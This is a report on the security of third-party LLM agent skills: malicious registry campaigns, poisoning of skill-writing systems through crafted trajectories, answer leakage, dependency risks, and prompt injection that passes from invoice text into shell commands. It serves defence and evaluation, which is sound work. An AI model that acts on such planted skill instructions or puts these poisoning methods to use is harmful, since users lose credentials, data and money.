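# Third-party skills for LLM agents: contamination, admission checks and the verification of claimed results

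## What an agent skill is and what it claims about itself

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that an LLM agent loads for a particular kind of task. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions one at a time, such as reading a file, running a command or calling a web service, until the task is finished. A team that fills in the same tax form every week can write the procedure once as a skill instead of pasting it into every conversation.

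A skill is only a folder, so it is easy to share. Public catalogues called registries hold hundreds of thousands of skills, and anyone who installs one adds a stranger's text and code to a system that can take actions. Many skills come with a claim that their tests pass, that the package is safe, or that it raises the success rate by a certain number of points. Someone has to decide whether to believe the claim and admit the skill.

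### The parts of a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, defines a skill as a directory containing at least one file, `SKILL.md`. The file opens with metadata (the "frontmatter", a short list of keys and values), followed by instructions in ordinary formatted text. The standard does not restrict how authors write those instructions. Other files are optional, and the standard suggests three folders for them.

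| Part | What it holds | When the model sees it |
| - | - | - |
| Name and description | What the skill does and when to use it | Always, from the start of a session |
| Body of `SKILL.md` | Steps, examples, edge cases | When the agent activates the skill |
| `references/` | Longer documentation | When the task needs it |
| `assets/` | Templates, images, lookup tables | When the task needs it |
| `scripts/` | Code the agent can run | Usually only the output |

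The metadata has six possible fields. Only the name (at most 64 characters) and the description (at most 1,024) are required. The other four cover the licence, the environment the skill needs, a list of pre-approved tools, and a free-form map called `metadata` in which a publisher can write anything. The author and version, if given, go in that map. There is no field for a signature, a test result, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents do. The project's own validator checks that the frontmatter is well formed and that the name follows the rules, so "valid" means only that a skill passes these formatting checks. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) rightly called the specification both "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

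*SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a skill more strictly than the `SKILL.md` format does, as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π the policy that turns observations and history into actions, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface through which an agent or another program calls it. This definition separates a skill from a tool, which performs a single operation such as a web search, and from a plan, which serves one task and is then discarded. `SKILL.md` files fit the definition loosely. The description gives C in prose, and the instructions and scripts together make up π. The format has no field for T, or for the parameters and return values that belong to R. In most published skills, the parts that Jiang and colleagues treat as a contract are text for a model to interpret.

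### How an agent selects and loads a skill

Agents load skills in stages to save room in the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at one time). At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, and leaves the rest of each skill on disk. The name and description take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word).

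Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how Claude handles one request in these stages. A user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary. Claude matches the request to the description of a skill called `pdf-processing` and reads its `SKILL.md` with an ordinary shell command, which brings the instructions into context. The instructions point to a second file about filling in forms, which Claude never opens because this task involves no form.

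Claude runs a skill's scripts through the shell and receives what they print, while the source code stays out of the context window. This is efficient, but it means the model can execute code it has never read. If an agent uses a skill without flagging a problem, that is no evidence that a person or a model has looked at the scripts.

Choosing a skill also takes judgement, which most agents leave to the model, according to Agent Skills' developer guide, *How to add skills support to your agent*. The model decides which skill is relevant from the list of descriptions. A user can also call a skill by name, but Destefanis (2026) points out in *Authoring Agent Skills* that when the model chooses, the match is probabilistic and no compiler confirms that the right skill fired. A badly described skill fails quietly, because the model either passes it over or loads it and ignores it. The publisher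 therefore writes the description both to tell human readers what the skill is for and to trigger the skill.

A skill's name also doesn't determine which package runs. The Agent Skills developers' guide says that, by universal convention, a skill stored with a project overrides one of the same name in the user's own folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does the opposite. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, personal skills override project skills. Two colleagues with identical folders on disk can therefore type the same name and get different skills if they use different agents.

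### Whose permissions a skill uses

When an agent uses a skill, it acts on the contents "with whatever permissions it holds", as Destefanis writes, so a skill for formatting spreadsheets can reach the user's mail if the agent can. What a skill can reach also depends on the product. Skills that run through Anthropic's API sit in a container without network access, but Anthropic notes that skills in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the computer.

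In Claude Code, the metadata field `allowed-tools` lists tools that the agent may use without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. Despite its name, the field does not limit the agent to those tools, and every other tool remains callable under the user's normal settings. Anthropic warns that a skill can use this field to give itself broad access. Claude Code honours the field for skills in a repository even when it runs non-interactively in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted.

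Claude Code also lets an author embed shell commands in the text of a skill. It runs them and inserts their output before the text reaches the model. It first checks each command against the permission rules but doesn't prompt the user, and the skill's own `allowed-tools` line can supply the approval, so one file can contain both a command and the permission to run it. Deny and ask rules in the user's settings still take precedence, an administrator can switch the feature off, and Claude Code doesn't run these commands on a user's machine if it downloaded the skill from the user's online account. Someone who installs a skill by hand and leaves the settings unchanged has none of these protections.

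### Where skills come from

Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard on 18 December. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect malicious skills, reports that OpenAI, LangChain, OpenClaw and others have since adopted it. The study names OpenClaw's ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP as representative registries. As of March 2026, ClawHub hosted more than 30,000 skills and SkillsMP had collected more than 546,000.

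A publisher puts a skill's folder in a catalogue, or registry, and a user installs the skill by copying the folder to a directory where the agent looks for skills. Some installers also accept a web address for a single `SKILL.md` or a compressed archive, which bypasses the registry. Registries may screen the skills they host. ClawHub combines its own pipeline with scans based on VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and has reason to do so because attackers have already used registries to spread malicious skills.

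An update replaces files in the skill's folder and can take effect sooner than a user might expect. Claude Code monitors its skill directories and applies an edited `SKILL.md` within the running session. For skills from a user's online account, it checks for changes about every ten minutes while someone is working. The version number in the metadata is free text, so it can stay the same when the contents change.

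### An example, and the three claims in it

The skill and publisher in this example are invented. An accounts department wants its agent to read supplier invoices and enter the supplier, invoice number, date and total in a table. Someone in the department finds a skill called `invoice-extraction` on a registry. Its folder holds a `SKILL.md`, a Python script that extracts text from PDF files, and a reference document on common invoice layouts. The publisher reports that an agent solved 26 of 50 tasks without the skill and 36 of 50 with it. A badge beside the listing reads "scan passed".

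The two counts and the badge are *stated verdicts*, meaning results that come with a skill and that the recipient did not compute. A line in a `SKILL.md` that reads "all tests pass" would be another. Together, the counts and the badge make the skill look sound, but that impression mixes up three separate claims.

One claim is that this is the package its author published. To test this, the department could hash the folder it downloaded and compare the result with a hash obtained from the publisher through another channel. If the two match, nobody altered the files on the way. But the hashes would also match if the publisher had added a line to the script to send every invoice to an outside server.

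Another claim is that the skill does nothing beyond its stated purpose. The badge is weak evidence for this, because it records only that some scanning method found nothing. Wang and colleagues list the gaps in scanning: fixed rules can miss malicious code that its author has rewritten, text inside the package can mislead a model that reads it, and a trial run shows only the behaviour it triggers.

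The publisher's counts concern the remaining claim, that the skill improves results, and are not evidence that it behaves well. Wang and colleagues describe a skill that looks like a troubleshooting aid. Its `SKILL.md` asks the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it to a remote server. No single file contains all the steps of the theft. Such a skill could still be useful for troubleshooting, and an accurate measurement would show that benefit even though the skill was also stealing credentials.

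An authentic skill with nothing malicious in it can still make an agent perform worse, and a malware scan is not designed to catch this. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. They attribute the drop to wrong or overly specific rules of thumb.

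The claims do depend on each other in one respect, because a measurement or scan applies only to the exact files it was run on. If the publisher ran the 50 tasks in spring and has edited the instructions since, the count of 36 is for a different package from the one on offer, even if both have the same name. The department therefore needs to establish which package it has before it can use any other evidence, although this alone doesn't tell it what the package does.

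### What the publisher's numbers mean

Both counts come from a *verifier*, the test, program, model or person that labels each run a success or a failure. For invoices, it might be a short script that compares the total the agent entered with the total a clerk typed in by hand. Strictly, "36 of 50" means that the verifier accepted 36 of the 50 runs.

The count without the skill is there because a skill does nothing alone. It is inert text until a model reads it, as Destefanis puts it, so every test exercises the model and the skill together, and a capable model may solve many of the tasks unaided. Hence the measure of interest is the *skill lift*: the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it, on the same tasks with the same agent. For the invoice skill,

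lift = 36/50 − 26/50 = 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20,

so the publisher is claiming a lift of 20 percentage points.

Publishers can easily produce such a figure. Anthropic advises authors to run realistic prompts in a fresh session with the skill and again without it, since context left over from writing the skill would hide gaps in the instructions. Its skill-creator plugin automates the comparison, keeping the test cases in `evals/evals.json` inside the skill's directory and collecting the pass rates with and without the skill in `benchmark.json`. These records are useful to the author, but to a recipient they are still stated verdicts, because the publisher could have edited the files.

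The choice of tasks matters as much as the arithmetic. *Held-out tasks* are tasks that nobody used to write, tune or select the skill. If the publisher watched the agent fail on a Dutch invoice and then added a line about Dutch invoices to the instructions, that invoice is no longer held out. An invoice that reached the accounts department this morning is still held out, because nobody could have used it to develop the skill. Test cases like those that skill-creator stores will often not be held out, because the plugin exists to help authors revise a skill against them.

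### The decisions in order

The department first has to check whether the folder is the one the publisher released, what else it pulls in, and whether it does anything not mentioned in the description. These checks have to come before any trial, because trying the skill means running its script with the agent's permissions. To assess the claim, the department then needs to know what the publisher's 50 tasks were, what verifier labelled the runs, and how a figure of 20 points could be wrong even if the publisher is honest.

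It can then recompute the result by running the evaluation again under its own control, or rely on the publisher's figure to save the expense. Next it decides on *admission*, which is whether the agent may load the skill and with which permissions. An admitted skill needs maintenance for as long as it stays installed, because the publisher can change the folder and the model that reads it may change too.

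## How contamination gets into a skill

*Contamination* is anything in a skill, or in the evidence for it, that makes the agent worse or the stated verdict false, whether or not anyone intended it. An accounts department considering `invoice-extraction` could be dealing with a criminal publisher, since criminals have published many skills. But an honest developer can also publish a contaminated skill. The developer's software might have written the skill from logs that someone else had tampered with, the test script might have accepted wrong totals, or the test invoices might have ended up in the reference document. A check that exposes one of these problems can miss the others.

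### A publisher plants harmful instructions

At the end of January 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

Nearly all of the 335 skills worked the same way. Each had professional-looking documentation for something people want, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. A "Prerequisites" section told the reader to install a helper program before using the skill. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal. Both led to malware, which on the Mac was Atomic Stealer. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month, and it collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys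 for other computers and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

The malware was therefore somewhere else, and the skill only had to get someone to fetch it. Most known cases use this trick. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for malware detectors, includes 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) use a fake prerequisite.

Some of the other malicious skills in Koi's audit were harder to spot. Two offered a working search of Polymarket, a prediction market, but their code contained a backdoor, about 180 lines in, that opened during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

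To publish skills on ClawHub, attackers needed only a GitHub account at least one week old, The Hacker News reported. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account. By 5 February the team had attributed 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's history to twelve accounts. Koi's own count, updated on 16 February, was 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The new categories included fake security scanners and PDF tools, so an invoice skill with a PDF script would have fitted in well.

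These counts vary too much to give the odds that a particular skill is malicious. Koi's first audit gives a rate of 12%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 in a ClawHub snapshot of 20 April, just under 1%. Wang and colleagues, who scanned seven registries, confirmed 400 among about 150,000, or roughly 0.3%. The two lower figures are minimums, because reviewers examined only the skills that a detector had flagged. Counting rules also differ. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counted every republished copy separately in its total of 76 confirmed cases. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the April cases, so the risk depends heavily on who published the skill and when the user found it.

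How many people the campaign harmed is unknown. Koi identified the malware and the servers behind it but gave no number of victims. The closest figure is from Antiy CERT, which found 60 packages from a single account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. That figure could overstate or understate the harm. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones. A download also did no harm until a user or an agent followed the fake installation step, and researchers who audit a registry download skills too. However, the 60 packages were only about 5% of those Antiy CERT had found.

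It is also unclear how quickly the registry removed the skills. Antiy CERT wrote in early February that most were gone, but the April snapshot still contained 354 from the most prolific account. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills confirmed in April remained identifiable in the registry's records. Removing a listing does not remove the copies people have already installed.

ClawHub responded by adding a reporting button and then automated scanning. But Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked between February and May. One was a trading assistant with the familiar fake prerequisite, which ClawHub's automated audit had rated "Pass". Another contained a file too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Wang and colleagues also found 262 previously undisclosed malicious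 skills in three registries that claim to run security checks. The "scan passed" badge beside the invoice skill is the same kind of evidence as ClawHub's "Pass" rating, so it doesn't establish that the skill is safe.

One of the five skills Unit 42 identified carried no malware. It offered advice on banks and brokerages, and instructed the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's server before answering and always use the affiliate links in it. The publisher could change that list at any time after installation. A malware scanner has nothing to detect because the harmful part is an instruction written in ordinary prose.

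### Software writes a skill from poisoned records

Some skills are written by a language model, which condenses a batch of records of an agent system's past runs, known as *trajectories*, into a skill with a name, a description and a procedure. A person who installs such a skill usually has no access to the trajectories behind it. An attacker who can add trajectories to the batch, for example through a shared pool of logs, can shape the skill without editing it directly.

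In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on two systems that write skills from experience, SkillX and Anything2Skill. Of the 150 trajectories they prepared, 65 contained a concealed harmful action, such as sending data to an outsider or making an unauthorised transfer. Another 65 described matching actions in openly malicious words, and 20 were clean. The simulated attacker could add records but could not edit the skill library or the code that extracts skills.

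Condensing poisoned trajectories into skills made the harm harder to detect. A language model acting as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned trajectories but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. Anything2Skill was more selective when it read the trajectories as documents. It produced skills from 41.5% of the poisoned trajectories and from none of the openly malicious ones, and the judge flagged 44.4% of those skills.

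The judge's reliance on labels is part of the explanation. It flagged 36.7% of a sample of SkillX's skills when shown only their contents, but 10.0% when it also saw their harmless-sounding names and documentation. Human reviewers may well make the same mistake, and they can guard against it by reading a skill's code before its description.

Deleting the poisoned records did not stop the attacks. Ying and colleagues ran the same 25 attack-oriented tasks under three conditions. The harmful behaviour occurred in 68.0% of tasks when a poisoned trajectory was placed directly in the model's context, in 40.0% when the model had the extracted skills instead, and in 32.0% when it had those skills after the source trajectories had been deleted. The researchers therefore report that 80% of the attacks survive cleanup. That figure compares eight tasks after deletion with ten before, which is too few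 to make it precise, and the difference of two tasks may be only variation between runs.

The percentage arises because the skill library is separate from the records, so deleting a record leaves the skill in place unless something links the two. The problem is worse for a published skill, because deleting a bad record from the publisher's system doesn't change the copies on other people's machines. Ying and colleagues recommend carrying *provenance* (the record of who made a skill, from what, and in which versions) from each trajectory to every skill derived from it, so that withdrawing a trajectory prompts a review of those skills.

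Their attack success rates, 56.2% of attack-oriented tasks on SkillX and 89.2% on Anything2Skill, deserve less weight. In the first library, 305 of the 356 skills were poisoned, and the second held only skills made from poisoned records. Few real libraries have such a high proportion of poisoned skills. No action ran against a live service. A task counted as a success for the attacker if the selected skill triggered the study's own detectors, so a skill that evaded them would have counted as a failure. A single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, did all the extracting, selecting and judging.

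The same caution applies to the defences they tried. On SkillX, a monitor that blocked risky actions at run time stopped every attack in 15 tasks. When the researchers added a safety review of each new skill before it entered the library, two attacks got through, apparently because the review changed which skills the agent selected. On Anything2Skill, the monitor's original rules barely helped, and the researchers had to extend them after seeing what the rules had missed.

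The trajectories in SkillJack contained something harmful, which a careful reader could in principle have found. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only genuine successes that had passed verification, so its records contained nothing harmful to find. The attack exploits overgeneralisation. A behaviour succeeds several times under the conditions where it is right, and the system then writes a skill that keeps the behaviour but omits the conditions. For example, the rule "the total is the last amount on the page" works for one supplier's invoices but fails when another supplier prints a deposit below the total.

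The attacker in this study could choose which successful runs the system learned from and attach notes to them, but could not alter the runs, their results or the finished skill. Fifteen runs went into each skill. Zhang and colleagues tested two skill-writing systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, on three benchmarks: HANS (judging whether one sentence follows from another), PAWS (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing) and DS1000 (writing data-analysis code).

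| System and benchmark | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with it | Attack success rate |
| - | - | - | - |
| AutoSkill, HANS | 94.00% | 24.00% | 73.68% |
| AutoSkill, PAWS | 80.00% | 57.62% | 17.86% |
| AutoSkill, DS1000 | 53.57% | 44.05% | 30.56% |
| Trace2Skill, HANS | 92.00% | 13.00% | 71.05% |
| Trace2Skill, PAWS | 78.57% | 3.81% | 95.71% |
| Trace2Skill, DS1000 | 53.57% | 35.95% | 36.64% |

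The 95.71% attack success rate reported in the abstract is the highest of six results, and the lowest is 17.86%. On PAWS, which asks yes-or-no questions, the agent scored 3.81%, far worse than guessing, so the skill must be leading it to the wrong answer almost every time. In that same setting, the attack succeeded more often with more recorded runs, rising from 23.50% with five to 73.50% with ten and 95.71% with fifteen.

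The results on PAWS with Trace2Skill fit poorly with the explanation that the attack works by spreading a rule to cases where it doesn't belong. The agent already applied the targeted rule in 98.57% of cases without the attack, and this rose only to 99.52% with it. Accuracy still fell sharply, so the attack does harm, but how it does so is less clear.

Zhang and colleagues also ran SkillJack on their two systems and got a complete harmful skill in 3 of 18 attempts, all three on Trace2Skill. This counts against Ying and colleagues' claim that the risk comes from learning skills from experience in general, not from particular implementations. In the larger comparison, though, SkillJack reached 84.41% on PAWS with Trace2Skill, so the results seem to depend heavily on the system and task.

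The main SkillPoison experiments did not test cleanup. Ordinary cleanup would probably remove nothing, since a search for failed or suspicious runs would find none. The department would be more likely to notice the problem if it ran the skill on invoices with unfamiliar layouts.

### A failed run becomes good practice

A system that writes skills from past runs can also produce contaminated skills without an attacker, because it relies on a verifier's labels and verifiers make mistakes. A *mislabelled result* is a failed run recorded as a success, or a successful run recorded as a failure. The first kind, called a *false pass*, is the dangerous one for skill-writing.

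Suppose the invoice publisher's verifier checks only that the agent entered some amount in the "total" column. The agent enters the amount before tax, and the verifier accepts it. The system then searches its successful runs for a procedure to keep and writes "take the figure labelled Subtotal" into the skill. From then on, the agent repeats the mistake whenever it follows the skill. If the publisher evaluates the finished skill with the same verifier, the skill passes.

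Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, measured how an incorrect skill affects an agent. They drew 30 tasks at random from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Before the test, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills. Both skills in a pair had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. A different model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted the 30 tasks under each condition, with the skills frozen.

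| Skills supplied | Success rate |
| - | - |
| None | 23.0% |
| Correct | 40.0% |
| Incorrect | 20.0% |

These figures have no uncertainty estimates because the results for individual tasks and repeated runs were unavailable. In whole tasks, they come to about seven with no skill, twelve with a correct skill and six with an incorrect one. The gap between correct and incorrect skills is about six tasks, but the gap between an incorrect skill and no skill is only about one, which could easily be chance. The test therefore gives some reason to think that a wrong rule forfeits the benefit of a right one, but very little reason to think that it leaves the agent worse off than having no skill.

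It also does not show every step from a false pass to a bad skill. GPT-5.5 wrote the incorrect rules deliberately, whereas a rule saved from a mislabelled run might be subtler, or right most of the time. It is unknown how many published skills began as mislabelled runs.

In other experiments by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, which were closer to ordinary use, agents wrote guidance for themselves from their own past runs. Discarding that guidance after one use worked better than storing it for later tasks in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, the success rate was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same benchmark, the difference was only 3.3 points. These results don't show that wrong labels were the cause, since guidance from a correctly labelled run can also be a poor fit for the next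 task. But they suggest that a skill written automatically from experience needs evidence of its own before anyone keeps it.

A quality filter gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before the agent stored it, success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers gave the selected skills to an agent that otherwise wrote fresh guidance for each task, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approval by a capable model evidently did not make those skills useful to every agent. A wrong rule can also remain after the skill containing it is gone, because later skills may be built from runs that the rule influenced.

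### The skill contains the answers

A publisher's tasks can find their way into the skill. Suppose that the reference document in `invoice-extraction`, supposedly a guide to common layouts, includes worked examples for ten of the 50 test invoices, complete with their totals. The agent had failed on exactly those ten without the skill. With it, the agent looks them up, gets all ten right and does neither better nor worse on the other 40:

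lift on the other 40 tasks = 26/40 − 26/40 = 0.

Ten copied answers account for all 20 of the claimed percentage points. The verifier's count of 36 out of 50 is accurate, because the agent did enter those totals correctly. The mistake is to treat that count as a forecast for the department's own invoices, none of which are in the document.

A skill can be contaminated without the publisher cheating. An author who revises a skill after a failure, as with the Dutch invoice, may paste the test case into it. If the test files that skill-creator stores with a skill include the expected answers, an agent that can open them during the evaluation may also read the solution before it starts. Separately from anything in the skill's folder, answers can leak from a public benchmark into the model.

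A skill like this contains no malware, and its instructions may be correct. The department would lose little by installing it, apart from the improvement it expected. Only the stated verdict is wrong, and neither a security scan nor a rerun of the publisher's 50 tasks would reveal that.

The routes can also combine, as when a publisher of malware adds copied answers to make a skill look good.

| Route | Is there an attacker? | Does the agent get worse? | Is the stated verdict false? | Which check could show it? |
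| - | - | - | - | - |
| Planted instructions | Yes | Not necessarily at the advertised task, but it can leak data or run malware | A safety rating is false; a success rate may be accurate | Reading every file, then watching in isolation what the skill installs and contacts |
| Poisoned records | Yes | Yes, where the learned action is harmful or the rule does not apply | Possibly, if the publisher's tasks or scans miss those cases | Tracing the skill to its source records, and testing it under unfamiliar conditions |
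| A failed run saved as a success | No | It may lose the benefit of a correct skill; harm below the no-skill level is uncertain | Yes, if the same faulty verifier produced it | Labelling a sample of runs again with an independent, stricter verifier |
| Answers inside the skill | Not necessarily | Usually not | Yes, as a forecast for new tasks | Searching the folder for test cases, and running held-out tasks |

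## Checking the package: identity, dependencies and undeclared behaviour

The accounts department can do most of its checking without running `invoice-extraction`. It can establish which files it has and what other software they bring in, then read the files for behaviour that the description leaves out. A trial run in an isolated environment should come last, because by then the department will have a list of what the skill should do, and anything else will be easy to notice.

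### Which files are on the disk

The name `invoice-extraction` is not enough to identify a skill. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, downloaded 1,434,046 of the skills listed on SkillsMP in June 2026 and found that 58.7% had the same name as at least one other. Of the shared names, 99.3% were used for files with different contents. Only 20.1% of the skills had a version number. To identify the skill it is evaluating, the department needs the repository address, the folder path within it, and a hash of the contents.

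The hash should cover the whole folder. A small program can hash each file, list each hash beside its file path, and then hash the list. The final hash changes if anyone edits, adds or removes a file. A hash of `SKILL.md` alone would stay the same after someone rewrote the Python script.

The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the key's holder approved those exact contents. But the department has to get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who replaced the skill there could have replaced the key too. Without an independent source for the key, a valid signature on a first download proves little about who the publisher is. Signatures are more useful for later versions, because the department can check whether the same key signed them.

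A correctly signed skill can still be the wrong one. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes version rollback, an attack in which someone replaces a repaired skill with an older release that still has the flaw. The publisher did sign the older release, so the signature passes, and the department would notice only if it knew which version was the latest. Someone who steals the publisher's key can also sign any skill in the publisher's name.

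The package usually won't have a signature to check, so the department will be trusting whoever controls the repository. That may not be the person who earned its reputation. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 disclosure by the security company AIR, mentions 925 skills already in use whose repositories someone had taken over from the original maintainers.

*Pinning* means fixing an installation to one exact version, identified by a hash of its contents. The department can review one version, pin it and refuse all others, but this works only if the agent installs the pinned version. AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all fetched pinned plugins (add-ons that can contain skills) without checking that the files they received matched the pin.

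Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reported on 18 September that Microsoft had no fix for Copilot and that Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. AIR sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, but the two patches are good reason to accept the basic finding. A registry can't fully solve the problem, because the agent does the fetching. The department can easily run its own check by hashing the installed folder and comparing the result with the hash it recorded at review. If the two differ, the pin failed, whatever the agent reported.

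### What the skill brings with it

Suppose the script in `invoice-extraction` uses a PDF library and gets exchange rates from an online service, and `SKILL.md` instructs the agent to pass the finished table to another skill, `table-export`. The library, the service and `table-export` are all outside the folder the department has just hashed.

Jia and colleagues represent such dependencies as a graph, with arrows from each skill to the packages (code libraries), services (programs it reaches over a network) and other skills it relies on. The graph also includes the dependencies of those packages and skills, but not those of services, which run on someone else's machines.

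The tool SkillDepAnalyzer first collects clues about dependencies from the metadata, instructions and scripts, such as an installation command or the name of another skill. It checks each clue in context, because a package that appears only in a troubleshooting example is not a dependency. Doubtful clues are kept as notes outside the dependency graph. The tool then looks up each confirmed skill and package and repeats the process.

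Conventional inventory tools work poorly on skills because they rely on a machine-readable list of dependencies, and only 1.4% of the skills had a field that could hold one. Jia and colleagues tested SkillDepAnalyzer on 500 skills that two researchers had annotated by hand. It found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct. On packages alone, its F1 score (which combines those two rates, with a maximum of 1) was 0.93, compared with 0.58 for the best conventional tool.

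In the full collection, 36.6% of skills had at least one direct dependency. Most of their dependency graphs were small, but a few were very large. For example, `windows-95-web-designer` lists three other skills and no packages, but those skills bring in 1,754 packages. Among the skills with dependencies, 22.4% acquired packages only through other skills. Someone who read only the top-level `SKILL.md` would have concluded that these skills used no packages.

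Known malware can also arrive through dependencies. Jia and colleagues found 194 skills linked to public reports of malicious skills, 26 of them only through a dependency. In one repository, other skills could still use copies of a skill that researchers had already reported as malicious. Indirect links were much more common for axios, a JavaScript package that attackers had once compromised. Of the 3,413 skills that depended on axios directly or indirectly, 3,345 (98%) never named it themselves.

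These counts are leads for a reviewer, not confirmed infections, because a skill that uses axios may not have the compromised version. But many installation instructions don't specify a version, so the user gets whichever one the package registry serves that day.

The department therefore has to examine `table-export` in the same way, and then whatever it relies on. It should record the source and exact version of each item, as programmers do in a lockfile. Sometimes it will have to review a group of skills together because they depend on one another. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.4% had such a loop somewhere in their dependency graphs. If exporting a table requires hundreds of packages, refusing the dependency is probably a better use of time than reviewing them all.

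### Flaws that honest authors leave

A vulnerability scanner run on that list will probably raise alarms, most of them about old libraries. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how much such alarms matter. They searched all 48,682 skills in a March 2026 copy of ClawHub for accidental flaws, not malware.

An invoice skill is a good example of this danger. A supplier, or someone posing as one, sends an invoice containing text meant for the agent. The agent copies a value from the invoice into the command that starts the skill's script. If the script handles that value carelessly, the attacker's text can run as code on the department's computer, even though the skill's author meant no harm.

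Of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies the researchers could resolve to exact versions, 1,555 (49.6%) relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78.3% of those, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. A fixed release nearly always existed by then, so it is reasonable to require a newer version before admitting a skill.

A vulnerable library endangers the user only if something can reach the vulnerable code. Many skills listed packages that they never loaded or needed only for development. When the researchers traced the code by hand, they found a path from the agent's input to the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills. Confirmed flaws in the skills' own scripts were more common. Automated analysis flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed 315. Another 22 skills printed a real password or key where the agent could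 read it, including when following a later malicious instruction. Allowing for overlap, 381 skills, or 0.8% of the registry, had a confirmed risk.

Li and colleagues then tried to exploit the suspected flaws. They ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent and planted a harmless test command in the outside content that the agent processed. The command ran in 97 cases, but the researchers could show that it had run through a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 of them. In 95 of the 97, the agent had copied the planted text into its own command line, and the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) executed it before the skill started. Manual review had found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

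Most of the danger came from how the agent ran commands. When the researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks with the agent's usual shell, 92 worked again. When they replaced the shell with a tool that passes text to a program without interpreting it, only 10 did. An accounts department that can make this change to its agent will gain more protection from it than from weeks of tracking down old libraries, and the protection covers every skill it installs.

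The count of 10 is a minimum. Another 18 skills reached the suspect code but stopped because a component was missing. The agent also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might be less likely to copy suspicious text. In a small pilot, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code. Values that look like ordinary web addresses or dates are harder to refuse, because the skill needs them to work.

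Pinning the dependencies is sensible, but a department that pins a library becomes responsible for noticing when that version needs replacing. Li and colleagues cite research showing that pinning alone does not defend against supply-chain attacks, and other research that found fewer outdated and vulnerable dependencies in projects that let versions float.

### Reading for behaviour that the description omits

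The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search for text often found in unsafe packages, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. These rules take little compute and always produce the same result for the same package, but they can't distinguish a dangerous instruction from a warning against it.

Li and colleagues applied twelve rules for detecting risky installation instructions to the `SKILL.md` files on ClawHub. The rules matched 3,440 skills, but after reviewing samples, the researchers estimated that about 910 of these contained a risky instruction. One rule, intended to find instructions that expose a secret, accounted for 2,232 of the matches because it also matched security warnings and placeholder text. The skills' installer scripts yielded only about 40 genuine cases, so a scanner that checked only those scripts would have missed most of the risky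 instructions.

A language model can recognise a warning as a warning, but it also dismisses real problems. Li and colleagues gave a model the 848 skills with suspected code flaws and asked it to confirm them. When the model saw a few lines around each suspect command, it kept 90.5% of the real flaws, but only 60.0% of the cases it confirmed were real. When it saw the whole function, 66.5% of the cases it confirmed were real, but it kept only 63.5% of the real flaws. The researchers decided that no automatic method was good enough and reviewed every case themselves.

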